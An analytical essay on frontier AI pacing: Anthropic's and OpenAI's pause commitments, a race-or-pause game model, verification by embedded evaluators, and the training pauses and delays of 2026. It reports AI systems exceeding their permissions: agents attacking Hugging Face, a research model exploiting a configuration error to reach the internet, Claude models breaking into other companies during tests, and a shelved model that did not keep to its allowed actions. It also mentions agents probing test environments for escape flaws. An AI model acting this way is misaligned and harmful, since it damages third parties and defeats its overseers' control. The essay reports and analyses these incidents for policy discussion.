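Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. According to Dawn, the company repeated the point in June, saying that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it thought was missing. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers to agree on what should trigger it, what should end it and who should oversee it.

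Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of the new framework, found the change understandable but worrying. He thought that if there were no fixed point at which the company must stop, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but the exception removes the promise to pause when rivals are close, which is when the promise would have mattered. A developer far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing much and hardly needs a rule to make it do so. The exception is also very wide. Amodei himself says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could almost always argue that its lead was too small.

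### Can a company slow down alone?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study these problems directly. AI is also increasingly helping to build AI, and he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

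His plan has three steps. First, each developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first step on its own. The second requires other companies to take part and, because of competition law, governments to support it. Mowshowitz reads the company's share prospectus to mean that any pacing beyond embedded evaluators will happen only if the whole industry takes part.

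A company can slow its own work but not its competitors', so by slowing down it might lose its place at the frontier without making the world much safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company then moves faster than it thinks wise, even if all of them act in good faith. They add that investors have already bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down either.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises a model that helps to show when an agreement to pause could work. The model comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Two players decide whether to race or pause, and their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause, but each fears the other will cheat.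 In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The bigger the prize, the less room there is for any agreement. So leaders who say the winner will take everything make agreement harder, and President Trump responded to calls for pacing by saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

An agreement also needs some way to detect cheating. The newspaper compares AI with nuclear weapons, where the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from far away. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could help because they could see from inside what a company was training, but they would have to be in every company that matters. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

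The claim that no company can slow down alone is therefore true of the industry's overall risk, but not of the risk from a company's own models. Anthropic can make its next model less dangerous by waiting, whatever Google does. If Anthropic's models are among the most capable, that has some value even if no other company slows down.

Anthropic slowed down somewhat in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. The government would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also impose a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successor, and could stop models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei wants the wait to last 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. A company that waited 90 days alone could lose most or all of its lead,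 but if every company waited, they would all keep roughly the same positions.

OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours, proposing instead flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Critics question Amodei's motives and his choice of who would enforce the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed new rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan doesn't say how to control the officials who could shut a model down. Both objections are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the law, but weaker reasons to have no law. China's government is also unlikely to join soon. Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold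 War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed valuable work several times in 2026, although the decision rule and the race both suggest this should be rare.

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Altman said OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The company reported "significant costs and delays" but gave no total. Its new monitoring adds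 an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule could have stopped the evaluation in June. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

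OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what the pause cost.

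OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, a few weeks before its planned release. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. The company's own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This may have been the most expensive of OpenAI's decisions, because the company had a nearly finished product to sell. The lost revenue isn't public, and it is unclear what has happened to the model since.

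Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking skills over the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after it discovered that Claude models had broken into other companies during such tests. The company described the measures on 31 August but does not seem to have said what they cost.

The delay Amodei announced in November moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, to January 2027. He said no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

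Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" given how close his rivals are. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, so the competition is real. But smaller research projects continue during the delay. METR also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If work that once took a year now takes six months, a six-week delay cancels less than a quarter of the time saved.

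Press accounts attribute these five decisions to management and report no orders from a board committee, trust or regulator, though one may have given orders in private. By contrast, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June.

### Law, reputation or conviction?

Legal exposure explains OpenAI's pauses fairly well. Its agents had already broken into another company, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by them. If OpenAI had carried on without changes and the agents had broken into another, a court would probably have been much less forgiving. The same explanation fits Anthropic's summer suspension, but it fits the November delay less well, because no known law required the delay and, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it.

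Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to look careful, because it sells to banks and insurers and was about to go public. A reputation for safety also helps it hire. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If that is right, competition can push developers towards caution as well as away from it, at least on practices that outsiders can see.

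On the day of the announcement, one critic charged that Anthropic had missed its own schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against this, since Anthropic had already said in October that it was postponing the training to protect the model from theft. But the company may also have been late for ordinary reasons.

Conviction is the hardest explanation to test because it usually leads to the same actions as concern for reputation. Amodei has worried about AI risk since before he founded Anthropic, and he says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic decided not to build image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. That may be a real sacrifice, but an ordinary company might make the same choice to concentrate on what it does best.

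The three motives would sometimes lead to different behaviour. A company worried mainly about the law would relax once lawsuits became less likely, and one worried about its reputation would take less care with what outsiders never see, such as internal use of its models. A company acting from conviction would keep delaying a release even if its customers were leaving and nobody had asked it to wait. Anthropic may face that choice in January, if its safeguards still aren't ready and a rival has just released a better model.
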